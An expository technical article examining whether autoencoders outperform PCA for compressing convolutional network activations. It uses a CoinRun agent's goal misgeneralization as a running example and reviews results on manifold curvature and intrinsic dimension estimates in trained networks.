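# Compressing Convolutional Activations with Autoencoders Instead of PCA

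## Convolutional activations, regimes and the two ways to compress them

A convolutional neural network processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by passing small filters over them in a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer outputs a number, called an activation, for a given input. One layer can produce thousands of activations per image, so researchers who want to compare how a network behaves under different conditions often compress them first. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with straight axes, while an autoencoder, which is itself a neural network, can use curved ones.

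### From an image to 4,096 numbers

A convolutional layer applies kernels, which are small grids of weights, to its input. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how each kernel slides across the input and how, at each location, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. The grid of outputs from one kernel is a feature map. A layer with 64 kernels produces 64 feature maps, which are its output channels. If the input has several channels (a colour image has three), each kernel has a separate slice of weights for each one, and the layer adds up the products across all the slices.

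Written out, with a small extension for several input channels to the formula in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$a_{c,i,j} = \sigma\left(b_c + \sum_{m}\sum_{u=1}^{h}\sum_{v=1}^{w} F^{(c)}_{m,u,v}\, X_{m,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}\right)$$

where $X$ is the input, $m$ runs over its channels, $F^{(c)}$ is the kernel, $h$ and $w$ are its height and width, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. The function $\sigma$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Without $\sigma$ and the bias the whole operation would be linear. Dumoulin and Visin show this by writing a convolution as one multiplication by a sparse matrix, which in their example takes a 4 by 4 input, unrolled into 16 numbers, to 4 outputs. Nonlinearity enters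 through $\sigma$, and also through max pooling, a step that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

The running example is the last convolutional block of Impala, a network that many researchers use for agents that learn video games from pixels. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, describe its layout. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels passes through three blocks. Each block halves the grid by max pooling, so the side length falls from 64 to 32, then 16, then 8. The standard version has 16, 32 and 32 channels in its three blocks, and the version at double width has 32, 64 and 64. The last block of the wider network therefore outputs a tensor, meaning an array with more than two axes, of 64 channels by 8 rows by 8 columns:

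$$64 \times 8 \times 8 = 4{,}096 \text{ activations per frame.}$$

This width is an ordinary choice. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) tested Impala at one, two and four times its standard width. In a later competition, one entrant got his biggest single improvement from network changes that included this doubling, according to his account in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). The network then flattens the tensor into a vector and feeds it to a fully connected layer. Because the vector is so long, that layer holds 72.75% of the double-width network's 1,441,680 parameters, according to *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025).

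A researcher who runs the network on $n$ frames and records this block each time gets an $n \times 4{,}096$ data matrix, with one row per frame. Each row is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the set of all $n$ points is the activation cloud that PCA or an autoencoder has to compress.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, arranged activations differently, giving every position in every frame its own row and keeping only the channels as columns. In the running example, each frame would become 64 rows of 64 entries. This matrix is much narrower, but the compression cannot use information about where in the frame something happened. The long row keeps position, which matters a good deal in the case below.

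### Two regimes of one agent

A regime is a set of conditions under which the network runs. The normal regime is the reference, and the researcher fits the compressor to activations from this regime.

The case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it with the character starting at the far left of each level, a coin at the far right, obstacles in between, and no reward except for the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an Impala agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. They then tested it in levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of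 the level. Levels with the coin at the end are the normal regime here, and levels with the coin elsewhere are the changed one. (The example gives the agent the double-width network. At standard width the last block would have 2,048 activations.)

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. When the coin was in the middle of the level, their agent reached the end and typically ignored the coin. The raw success rate can hide this effect, because an agent that simply runs right will bump into many coins on the way. In the replication paper *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar base rate by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible, so the coin probably had some effect on its behavior.

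It is harder to tell from behaviour alone what went wrong inside the network. The agent has one stack of convolutional layers that feeds two outputs, a policy that chooses actions and a value estimate that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates over 950 images and found them much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference between images with and without a coin. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the value estimate was highest just before it. So the two outputs depend on different features of the frame, even though both use the same convolutional activations.

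Comparing activations could help locate this failure. If frames with a displaced coin produce activations that differ consistently from those of matching frames without one, the convolutional layers register the coin and the failure lies in how later layers use it. If there is no such difference, information about the coin has already been lost by the last block. A researcher could also check whether the changed regime's points fall inside the normal activation cloud, since points far outside it would give a warning that conditions had changed before anyone noticed odd behaviour. Langosco and colleagues worked from behaviour, value estimates and maps of which pixels influenced them. Brown and Young (2026) also relied on behaviour in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 convolutional agents in mazes and tried to predict from their training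 history which objects they would pursue in 276 unfamiliar environments.

The closest precedent for looking inside an agent's network is a study by Hilton and colleagues, who trained a different CoinRun agent with five convolutional layers and compressed the activations of the third. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a linear method that allows no negative weights. Several of the directions they found matched objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. To test the buzzsaw direction, they edited the network's weights to stop the agent from using it, and the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The agent evidently used the direction to avoid buzzsaws, but the direction held only part of what the network computes about them. All the activations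 came from ordinary play, so the study has no second regime to compare.

Comparing the 4,096 raw activations directly is difficult, partly because objects move. When a coin moves by one grid cell, its effect moves to other coordinates, so no single coordinate stands for "coin". Each coordinate can also respond to more than its own patch of the picture. Trumpp and colleagues calculate that a unit in Impala's last block can draw on a window 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the frame. Testing every coordinate separately at the usual 5% threshold would also flag about 205 of them even if the two regimes did not differ at all. Plain distances between full vectors add up every difference between two frames, including scenery and the agent's pose, which can easily hide a small effect of the coin.

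### Principal component analysis

PCA replaces the original coordinates with $k$ new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the recorded activation vectors, each of length $d = 4{,}096$. The procedure has five steps, given here in the notation of Chen (2026), *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, with the mean written out.

1. Centre the cloud. Compute the mean vector $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$ and subtract it from every $x_i$.
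2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activations varies together:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$
For the running example it has 4,096 rows and columns, and about 8.4 million distinct entries.
3. Find its eigenvectors, the directions $u_j$ of unit length for which $\Sigma u_j = \lambda_j u_j$. They are at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ equals the variance of the cloud along $u_j$. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue down and put the first $k$ into a matrix $U_k$.
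4. Project each vector: $z = U_k^\top(x-\mu)$. These $k$ numbers are the compressed form.
5. Reconstruct: $\hat{x} = \mu + U_k z$.

Two quantities say how much the compression has kept. The reconstruction error of a vector is its squared distance from its reconstruction, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. The explained variance is the share of the cloud's total variance that lies along the retained directions:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

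PCA's average reconstruction error on the data used to fit it equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so higher explained variance means lower average error.

Suppose a layer with two units produces the activations (5, 4), (4, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 1) on four inputs. The mean is (3, 3), and the covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 4.5, along the direction (1, 1) in which both units rise together, and 0.5, along the perpendicular direction. PCA with $k = 1$ reduces the point (5, 4) to the single number 2.12 and reconstructs it as (4.5, 4.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The other three points have the same error. The explained variance is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

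Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give an example from palaeontology with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component reflected overall size and explained 78.8% of the variance, and the second reflected an aspect of shape and explained 16.7%. They also mention 70% of total variance as a common cut-off for choosing $k$, but call it subjective. No other set of $k$ directions gives a lower total squared error on the fitted data, so PCA gives the best flat approximation to the cloud, though any flat approximation may fit a curved cloud poorly.

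### The autoencoder

An autoencoder keeps the last two steps of PCA, compression and reconstruction, but learns both from the data. Its first half, the encoder $q_\phi$, maps an activation vector to a short list of numbers, the latent code:

$$z = q_\phi(x), \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^k, \quad k < d$$

The length of the list, $k$, is the latent width. The second half, the decoder $p_\theta$, maps the code back to a full vector, $\hat{x} = p_\theta(z)$. The symbols $\phi$ and $\theta$ stand for the weights of the two halves. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total reconstruction error over the recorded vectors:

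$$\min_{\phi,\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| x_i - p_\theta(q_\phi(x_i)) \|^2$$

Chen points out that PCA minimises the same kind of sum, but with the encoder and decoder restricted to linear maps built from orthonormal directions. A typical autoencoder has nonlinear functions such as the ReLU in both halves, so its reconstructions need not lie on a flat surface. It produces no eigenvalues, but reconstruction error has the same meaning for both methods, so they can be compared at the same $k$. An autoencoder also requires choosing the number and type of layers, whereas PCA requires choosing only $k$ and how to scale the data.

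### The claim to examine

A common argument is that autoencoders are worth the extra trouble. *Global exploration of phase behavior in frustrated Ising models* (2020) uses one to compress simulated arrangements of magnetic spins because PCA is linear and so cannot detect nonlinear relationships among the variables. *A perspective on machine learning and data science* (2022), also on physics data, calls the autoencoder "generally more powerful because it employs nonlinear transformations".

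The argument for replacing PCA with an autoencoder seems even more natural for convolutional networks, which are nonlinear because they stack layers that each apply a ReLU. As the CoinRun character moves steadily through a level, the activation vector should therefore trace a curved path. PCA can fit only flat surfaces, so it must either cut across the bends or use extra components to follow them, whereas an autoencoder can fit a curved surface. The argument assumes that the nonlinear layers leave the activation cloud curved enough to matter, and that an autoencoder trained on a limited number of frames will find the curve.

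## What PCA loses when activations lie on a curved surface

PCA gives the best flat approximation to a cloud of activations, but that may not be what a researcher comparing regimes needs. If the cloud is curved, PCA can need more components than the number of coordinates required to locate a point on the surface, and keeping only a few components can project distant points to the same place. Even if the cloud is flat, a direction with little variance can matter most to what the network does.

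### The Eckart–Young theorem

*Statistical embedding* (2021) traces PCA to Karl Pearson, who in 1901 looked for the line that best fits a cloud of points. Carl Eckart and Gale Young published the general result in 1936. Stack the centred activation vectors into an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, and consider every matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$, meaning that all its rows lie in a single flat subspace of $k$ dimensions. The closest such matrix to $X$ is the PCA reconstruction, and its average squared error per row is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues:

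$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(B)\le k}\ \frac{1}{n}\|X-B\|_F^2 = \lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_d$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

For projections the proof is short. Take any $k$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ of unit length at right angles to each other. The variance they retain is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i^\top \Sigma\, v_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j \lambda_j, \qquad w_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i^\top u_j)^2$$

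where the $u_j$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each weight $w_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $k$. The sum is therefore largest when the $k$ largest eigenvalues get full weight and the others get none, which is what PCA does. The error is whatever variance remains.

The theorem compares flat surfaces only with other flat surfaces, though, and it counts only squared error.

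### More components than coordinates

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) uses the recorded positions of a person on a Ferris wheel as a simple example of curved data. One angle describes each position completely, but PCA fails to recover it because the positions form a circle, which spreads their variance over two components. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold, though a manifold can also be flat. The number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a manifold is its intrinsic dimension, which is one for the circle.

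PCA needs more components when the curve has more bends. In *Review of Neural Networks*, Fuge (2025) places points at $(\sin 2t,\ t^2,\ \cos 5t)$, where $t$ is a single number between −1 and 1, and adds a little noise. The intrinsic dimension is still one, but PCA needs all three components to explain the variance and reconstructs the points poorly from two.

A feature map can make the gap far larger. Suppose one of the 8 by 8 feature maps in the running example outputs 1 at a single cell and 0 at the other 63, and the active cell is equally likely to be anywhere. Two coordinates, row and column, describe everything that happens. Each cell has a mean activation of 1/64 and a variance of $1/64 - 1/64^2$. Two different cells are never active together, so their covariance is $-1/64^2$. The full covariance matrix is

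$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{64}\,I - \frac{1}{64^2}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of 64 ones. For any direction $v$ whose entries add up to zero, the second term vanishes and $\Sigma v = v/64$. There are 63 such directions at right angles to each other, so 63 eigenvalues equal 1/64. The remaining direction, in which all cells rise together, has an eigenvalue of 0 because the total activation is always 1.

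Each component therefore explains 1/63 of the variance. Two components explain 3.2%, and reaching 90% takes 57. Because the eigenvalues are all equal, there is no drop-off to use as a cutoff.

The single bright cell is an extreme case. Its 64 possible vectors are isolated points, each at the same distance from all the others, whereas a real response usually spills over into neighbouring cells, so that nearby positions give similar vectors. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the smoother case for idealised populations of neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred value of some stimulus, and all the response curves are shifted copies of one shape. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on how far apart their preferred values are, so each row of the covariance matrix is a shifted copy of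 the row above. Such a matrix has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of one row. For bell-shaped responses of width $\sigma$ around a circle of length 1,

$$\lambda_p \propto e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 p^2}, \qquad p = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \dots$$

Narrow responses make the eigenvalues fall slowly. With one coordinate, PCA needs roughly $0.44/\sigma$ components to capture 95% of the variance, where $\sigma$ is the response width. That is about six components for a width of 0.075 and about two for a width of 0.2. The number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and it exceeds 600,000 in one example with eight coordinates and broad responses. These results assume unlimited data and no noise, so recording more frames would not reduce the number of components.

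PCA loses less if the moving spot is a smooth bump. By the same formula, if the bump is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of one cell, on a map whose opposite edges join up, two components explain 26% of the variance and reaching 90% takes 13. That is far fewer than 57, but still several times the intrinsic dimension.

### Why convolution makes moving responses common

De and Chaudhuri had to assume that their neurons share one response curve. A convolutional layer has this property by construction, since every cell of a feature map applies the same kernel to its own patch of the input. If $T$ shifts a grid by one cell and $a(X)$ is the feature map for input $X$, then away from the edges

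$$a(TX) = T\,a(X)$$

The ReLU acts on each cell separately, so it preserves this relation. Max pooling makes the relation coarser. After Impala's three pooling steps, an object has to move 8 pixels across the frame to shift its response in the last block by one cell. Smaller movements change the pattern less regularly, and the edges of the frame also disturb it.

Anything that appears in different places in different frames, such as an enemy or a displaced coin, will still tend to produce a response that moves across the map. This movement can account for much of a layer's variance. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015) tested the image classifier AlexNet on images of a small black rectangle in various positions and proportions. Position alone accounted for 49.8% of the variance in the network's last pooling layer.

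Movement also affects what the components look like. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes PCA on small image patches, where the components are sine waves even when the patches come from a hand-drawn tiger. The waves arise because a patch can come from anywhere in the picture, so correlations between pixels depend only on the distance between them. The waves therefore don't reflect the picture's content. The leading components of a convolutional layer could be wavy for the same reason, and a researcher who read them as things the network detects would be misled.

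The number of components is also a poor guide to dimension. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes the usual practice of fixing a share of variance and taking the number of components needed to reach it as the dimension of the data. At a threshold of 90%, this gives 57 for the single bright cell, whose intrinsic dimension is 2. The count alone cannot distinguish a strongly curved surface with few coordinates from a flat cloud with many, because a round 63-dimensional cloud could have exactly the same covariance as the single bright cell. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) argues, from the layers of a trained image classifier, that curvature and dimension need not rise and fall together.

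### Distant points that land together

Extra components are only a nuisance if the researcher keeps them all, but people compress activations to keep just a few, often two or three for a plot. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* gives the example of a hollow sphere projected onto a plane, where the top and bottom merge and the empty space inside disappears. This projection can still be the best available by squared error, because squared error doesn't separately penalize putting two different points in the same place.

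For the single bright cell, all 63 directions have the same variance, so PCA has no basis for preferring any of them. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) warns that components with close eigenvalues may be arbitrary mixtures of more meaningful factors, and recommends interpreting the subspace they span together. Suppose the two retained components happen to be the sine and cosine waves that run from the top of the map to the bottom. They determine the bright cell's row but carry no information about its column, so all eight positions in a row land on the same point, including those at opposite edges of the frame.

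In an actual recording, the spot will by chance have visited some cells slightly more often than others, which breaks the tie. The first component then typically does little more than indicate the most visited cell, and the second does the same for the second most visited. These two components map the other 62 positions to nearly the same point.

This could easily spoil a comparison of regimes. If a coin always produces such a spot in one column in the normal regime and in another column in the changed regime, the raw activations of the two regimes never coincide. After projection onto the row waves, though, the two clouds of activations could overlap exactly, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer does not respond to the change.

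Merging can also be partial. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, counts the characters in a line to break it at the right place. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages traced a twisting curve with the count as its single coordinate, and the top six principal components held 95% of their variance.

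To explain an odd pattern of similarities along the curve, researchers built a toy model with 150 directions arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to those further away. They then kept only the top five principal components. In the full space, similarity fell to zero with distance and stayed there. After compression, it became negative at a moderate distance and positive again further out, so some directions that were at right angles in the full space looked somewhat alike. A nearest-neighbour search in the compressed space could therefore return unrelated points as if they were similar.

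De and Chaudhuri cite embedding theorems according to which a surface with $D$ coordinates generically fits into $2D+1$ dimensions with all its points kept distinct. For a surface with two coordinates, five dimensions would be enough. This may be far fewer than PCA needs to explain the variance. However, "generically" means for a typical map into those dimensions, and the map given by PCA's leading directions may not be typical. On symmetric data, these directions can leave out a whole coordinate, as the row waves do.

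### Little variance, large effect

The variance along a direction measures how much the activations change along it, not how much that change affects later layers. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, independent direction, and the next layer's output depends only on the second. The first principal component then explains 99% of the variance but retains no information about the output. The network can still function this way because a large weight in the next layer can make up for the small variance.

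Ordinary training can produce something similar. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network to compute two independent features of strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so the two were equally important to the task, and the network learned both perfectly.

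The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. In the layer just before the output, the first two principal components showed two clusters that the easy feature alone explained. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, where it stayed until they kept at least four. In a later account of this kind of experiment, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes over 50% of the variance to the easy feature and around 5% to the hard one.

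In the 2024 study, the researchers could flip the network's answer about the hard feature by shifting activations along its low-variance direction, and the answer about the easy feature didn't change. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the easy feature. As they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved into later principal components.

Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so part of it came from the order of learning. The researchers also point out that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

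The same study found similar imbalances, though not always in the same direction, in convolutional networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects in synthetic images. In plain convolutional networks, colour, the easiest of the three to learn, took up the most variance at the final pooling layer. In residual networks, which use shortcut connections to add a layer's input to its output, shape took up the most, although colour was still the easiest to learn. Researchers therefore cannot safely guess which features will end up in the components that PCA discards.

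In the CoinRun agent's frames, the coin is a small object surrounded by scenery, so it may account for a tiny part of the variance in the last convolutional block. If the first few components show no difference between frames with and without a displaced coin, the network may not have retained information about the coin, or PCA may have discarded it.

This problem arises just as easily when the activations form a flat cloud, so a more flexible compressor does not automatically solve it. Lampinen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that autoencoders trained on squared error also favour high-variance features, for the same reason. They were writing about sparse autoencoders, which have a wide middle layer and a penalty on the number of active units, but the reasoning also applies to narrow autoencoders. Rescaling each unit to equal variance before the fit changes the ranking of directions,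 but it gives the compressor no information about which ones the output depends on.

### A bent cloud that one component recovers

The moving spot might suggest that a curved cloud with a lot of unexplained variance has always lost something. A pair of ReLU units shows otherwise. Let $x$ be a standard normal number, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two units output

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

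For positive $x$ only the first unit is active, and for negative $x$ only the second. The cloud consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle, so one coordinate is enough to describe it, but no straight line fits it.

Each unit has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and variance $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.34. The product $a_1a_2$ is always zero, so their covariance is $-1/(2\pi)$, or about −0.16. The eigenvalues are

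$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac12 = 0.50, \qquad \lambda_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi \approx 0.18$$

The first component explains 73% of the variance. By the 90% rule it would not be enough. But its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and the projection of a point onto it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)}{\sqrt2} = \frac{x}{\sqrt2}$$

(The two means cancel.) One component therefore recovers $x$ exactly, despite the bend. The missing 27% of the variance lies along the second component, which depends only on $|x|$ and so adds no information once $x$ is known. The second component alone would be a bad choice because it maps $x$ and $-x$ to the same point.

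Two linear projections can locate even the single bright cell exactly. Multiplying each activation by its row number and summing the results gives the cell's row, and doing the same with column numbers gives its column. Together these projections explain 3.2% of the variance. PCA is unlikely to return them, because they explain no more variance than any other pair of directions.

PCA does better with the bell-shaped spot. The four leading components are the longest waves along the rows and columns. They explain only 53% of the variance, but they completely determine the spot's position. The character-counting curve behaves similarly. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear predictor of the count to the full activations, and it explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, even though the curve winds through six dimensions.

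PCA can leave variance unexplained without losing structure, because explained variance measures only how well a linear decoder can rebuild the activations. It doesn't measure whether the retained numbers still determine what the network was responding to, which is often more important when comparing regimes.

### From "nonlinear network" to "PCA fails"

PCA can preserve the underlying coordinate of a curved activation cloud, as the ReLU pair shows. The pair is therefore a counterexample to the claim that PCA fails on curved clouds, at least if failure means losing that coordinate. The common argument for autoencoders combines this claim with another, that networks with nonlinear layers produce curved clouds.

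The assumption that the activations lie on a curved surface may also be wrong. A ReLU network with max pooling is nonlinear only where units switch on or off or the pooling selects different cells. Between these switches, every layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so a flat patch of inputs produces a flat patch of activations. If the recorded frames cause few switches, or the switches contribute little variance, the full set of activations may lie close to a flat surface.

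Nonlinear processing can remove curvature. *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations* (2023) considers a signal that slides sideways. Its path through signal space is highly curved, so extending the path in a straight line gives bad predictions. Converting the signal's Fourier coefficients to amplitude and angle, a nonlinear operation, straightens the path.

*Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (2023) presents FlatNet, a network built to flatten curved surfaces in general. One test used images of a single handwritten digit, rotated by various angles and shifted up and down to form a curved surface with two coordinates. FlatNet took the Fourier transform of each image as input and mapped the data into a flat subspace. Because FlatNet was designed for this task, the result shows what a nonlinear network can do but is little evidence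 of what ordinary training will produce.

Brains are also nonlinear, but *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* finds that recorded visual responses to natural images lie in a linear manifold of about 150 dimensions. An autoencoder with two or three latent numbers would presumably do badly on such data, because the data vary widely in many directions and have no curvature for it to use.

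The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because activations can form a curved cloud even when the network is linear. If each image contains a single bright pixel at a random position, the covariance of the images has the same form as that of the moving spot before any network processes them. A purely linear convolution shifts its response along with the pixel, so its activations are curved because of movement in the input, without any ReLU.

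How much PCA loses depends on the shape of the activation cloud, which varies with the network, the layer and the recorded frames. De and Chaudhuri ask why PCA has worked so well on neural recordings if the underlying surfaces are so curved. They suggest, among other explanations, that simple experimental tasks limit how many dimensions the recorded activity can show. They also note that broad responses keep the number of components fairly low when there are few coordinates. Both could apply to the CoinRun agent. A unit in Impala's last block can draw on a window wider than the whole frame, so its response to an object may change only gradually as the object moves. In the normal regime, where the coin is always beside the end wall, the activations may also cover only a short, nearly straight piece of a surface that is strongly curved when the coin can be anywhere.

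## How curved the activations of trained convolutional networks are

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to measure the shape of activation clouds in convolutional networks, in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They found that PCA needed roughly 10 to 100 times as many components as their estimate of the intrinsic dimension, and concluded that the activations lie on curved surfaces. Later work reproduces many of their measurements but undermines the dimension estimate used in this comparison.

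### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Ansuini and colleagues used an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) describes the estimator.

1. For each activation vector $x_i$, find the distance $r_{i,1}$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_{i,2}$ to its second nearest.
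2. Compute the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$, which is at least 1.
3. Sort the ratios and let $F(\mu_i)$ be the share of them that are no larger than $\mu_i$.
4. Plot $-\log(1-F(\mu_i))$ against $\log \mu_i$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.
5. Repeat the calculation on random subsets, to check that the estimate stays roughly the same when the points are further apart.

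The slope gives the dimension because of how volume grows. Suppose the points are about equally dense out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_{i,2}$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball with a radius $m$ times smaller has $m^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad -\log(1-F(m)) = d \log m$$

A curved surface is nearly flat over a short enough distance, so using only two neighbours limits the influence of curvature and uneven density.

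The method gets less reliable as the dimension rises. By the formula above, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.039 in 18 and 1.0035 in 200. When the ratios are this close to 1, a slight distortion of the distances changes the estimate a lot. Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is accurate up to about 20 dimensions and too low beyond that, so they treat larger estimates as lower bounds.

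### Eighteen dimensions, two hundred components

The study covered 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet. The researchers recorded activations mostly at pooling layers, residual blocks and fully connected layers, using 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories (five dog breeds, koalas and butterflies). In nearly all the networks, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGGs and ResNets, it peaked between 100 and 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. Estimates for the last hidden layer, based on 2,000 images from all categories, ranged from about 12 to 25, and networks with lower estimates classified new images more accurately.

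The researchers also counted how many principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance. The last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 units, needed about 200, while TwoNN estimated its intrinsic dimension at about 18. The eigenvalues fell off smoothly, with no gap to suggest how many components to keep. This layer is fully connected, so these figures don't describe convolutional activations, but the researchers report similarly large differences at other layers.

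The researchers ran two controls. For the first, they generated an artificial Gaussian cloud with as many points as the VGG-16 data and the same covariance matrix. Everything PCA measures is therefore the same for both clouds. TwoNN nevertheless gave a much higher estimate for the artificial cloud, and that estimate grew with the number of points, while the estimate for the real activations stayed low and stable. (The paper puts the difference at two orders of magnitude, which seems too much for a plot whose axis has marks only at 10 and 100.)

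This control rules out the possibility that TwoNN gives low estimates for any cloud with this covariance, but it doesn't show that the cloud is curved. Straight lines can produce the same result. If many points are spread evenly along each of 200 straight lines that cross at right angles, PCA needs 180 components to explain 90% of the variance, but TwoNN gives about 1, because almost every point has its two nearest neighbours on its own line. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would give a far higher estimate. ReLU networks can produce flat pieces that meet at angles, so this kind of structure is a plausible alternative to curvature. An autoencoder might be able to exploit either one.

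The second control was a VGG-16 with random weights. Its number of principal components changed from layer to layer much as it did in the trained network, so that number is a poor measure of what a network has learned. The TwoNN estimate, by contrast, stayed nearly constant. The researchers suggest that random layers roughly preserve the low dimension of the input images. If so, the two measures differ widely even before training, and some of the gap probably comes from the photographs themselves.

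### Why the estimates cannot be taken literally

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that the rise in the early layers is impossible if the estimates track intrinsic dimension. Their proof uses the fact that the usual layers of a convolutional network are Lipschitz maps. A map $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ limits how much it can stretch distances:

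$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling, batch normalisation and shortcut connections all satisfy this, and so does any stack of them.

A layer $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ can lower the dimension of its data but can't raise it. If the inputs have dimension $d$ near $x$, the share of them within a distance $r$ of $x$ shrinks like $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks. The layer maps all of these inputs to within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so at least as large a share of the outputs lies within that distance. The share of outputs near $f(x)$ therefore cannot shrink faster than $r^d$, so their dimension there is at most $d$.

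Schulte and Rügamer show that if the images lie on several separate surfaces, perhaps one per category, the theorem applies to each surface separately. The estimates also rise for single ImageNet categories, so mixing categories alone doesn't explain the rise. Nor does consistent underestimation. If the estimates were always too low by a similar proportion, they would still track changes in the true dimension. But the true dimension never rises, so the proportion must change from layer to layer.

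A thin strip shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 points cover a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. The strip is two-dimensional, but the points are much further apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the true dimension hasn't changed.

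An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this explanation, although they ran it for another purpose. They brightened each image in a set of handwritten digits by a random amount, the same for every pixel in the image. This gave the images an extra way to vary, so it cannot have lowered their true dimension. The estimated dimension still fell from about 13 to about 3, presumably because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on the brightened images showed the rise and fall in estimated dimension seen in the large networks, which it had not shown when trained on the original digits.

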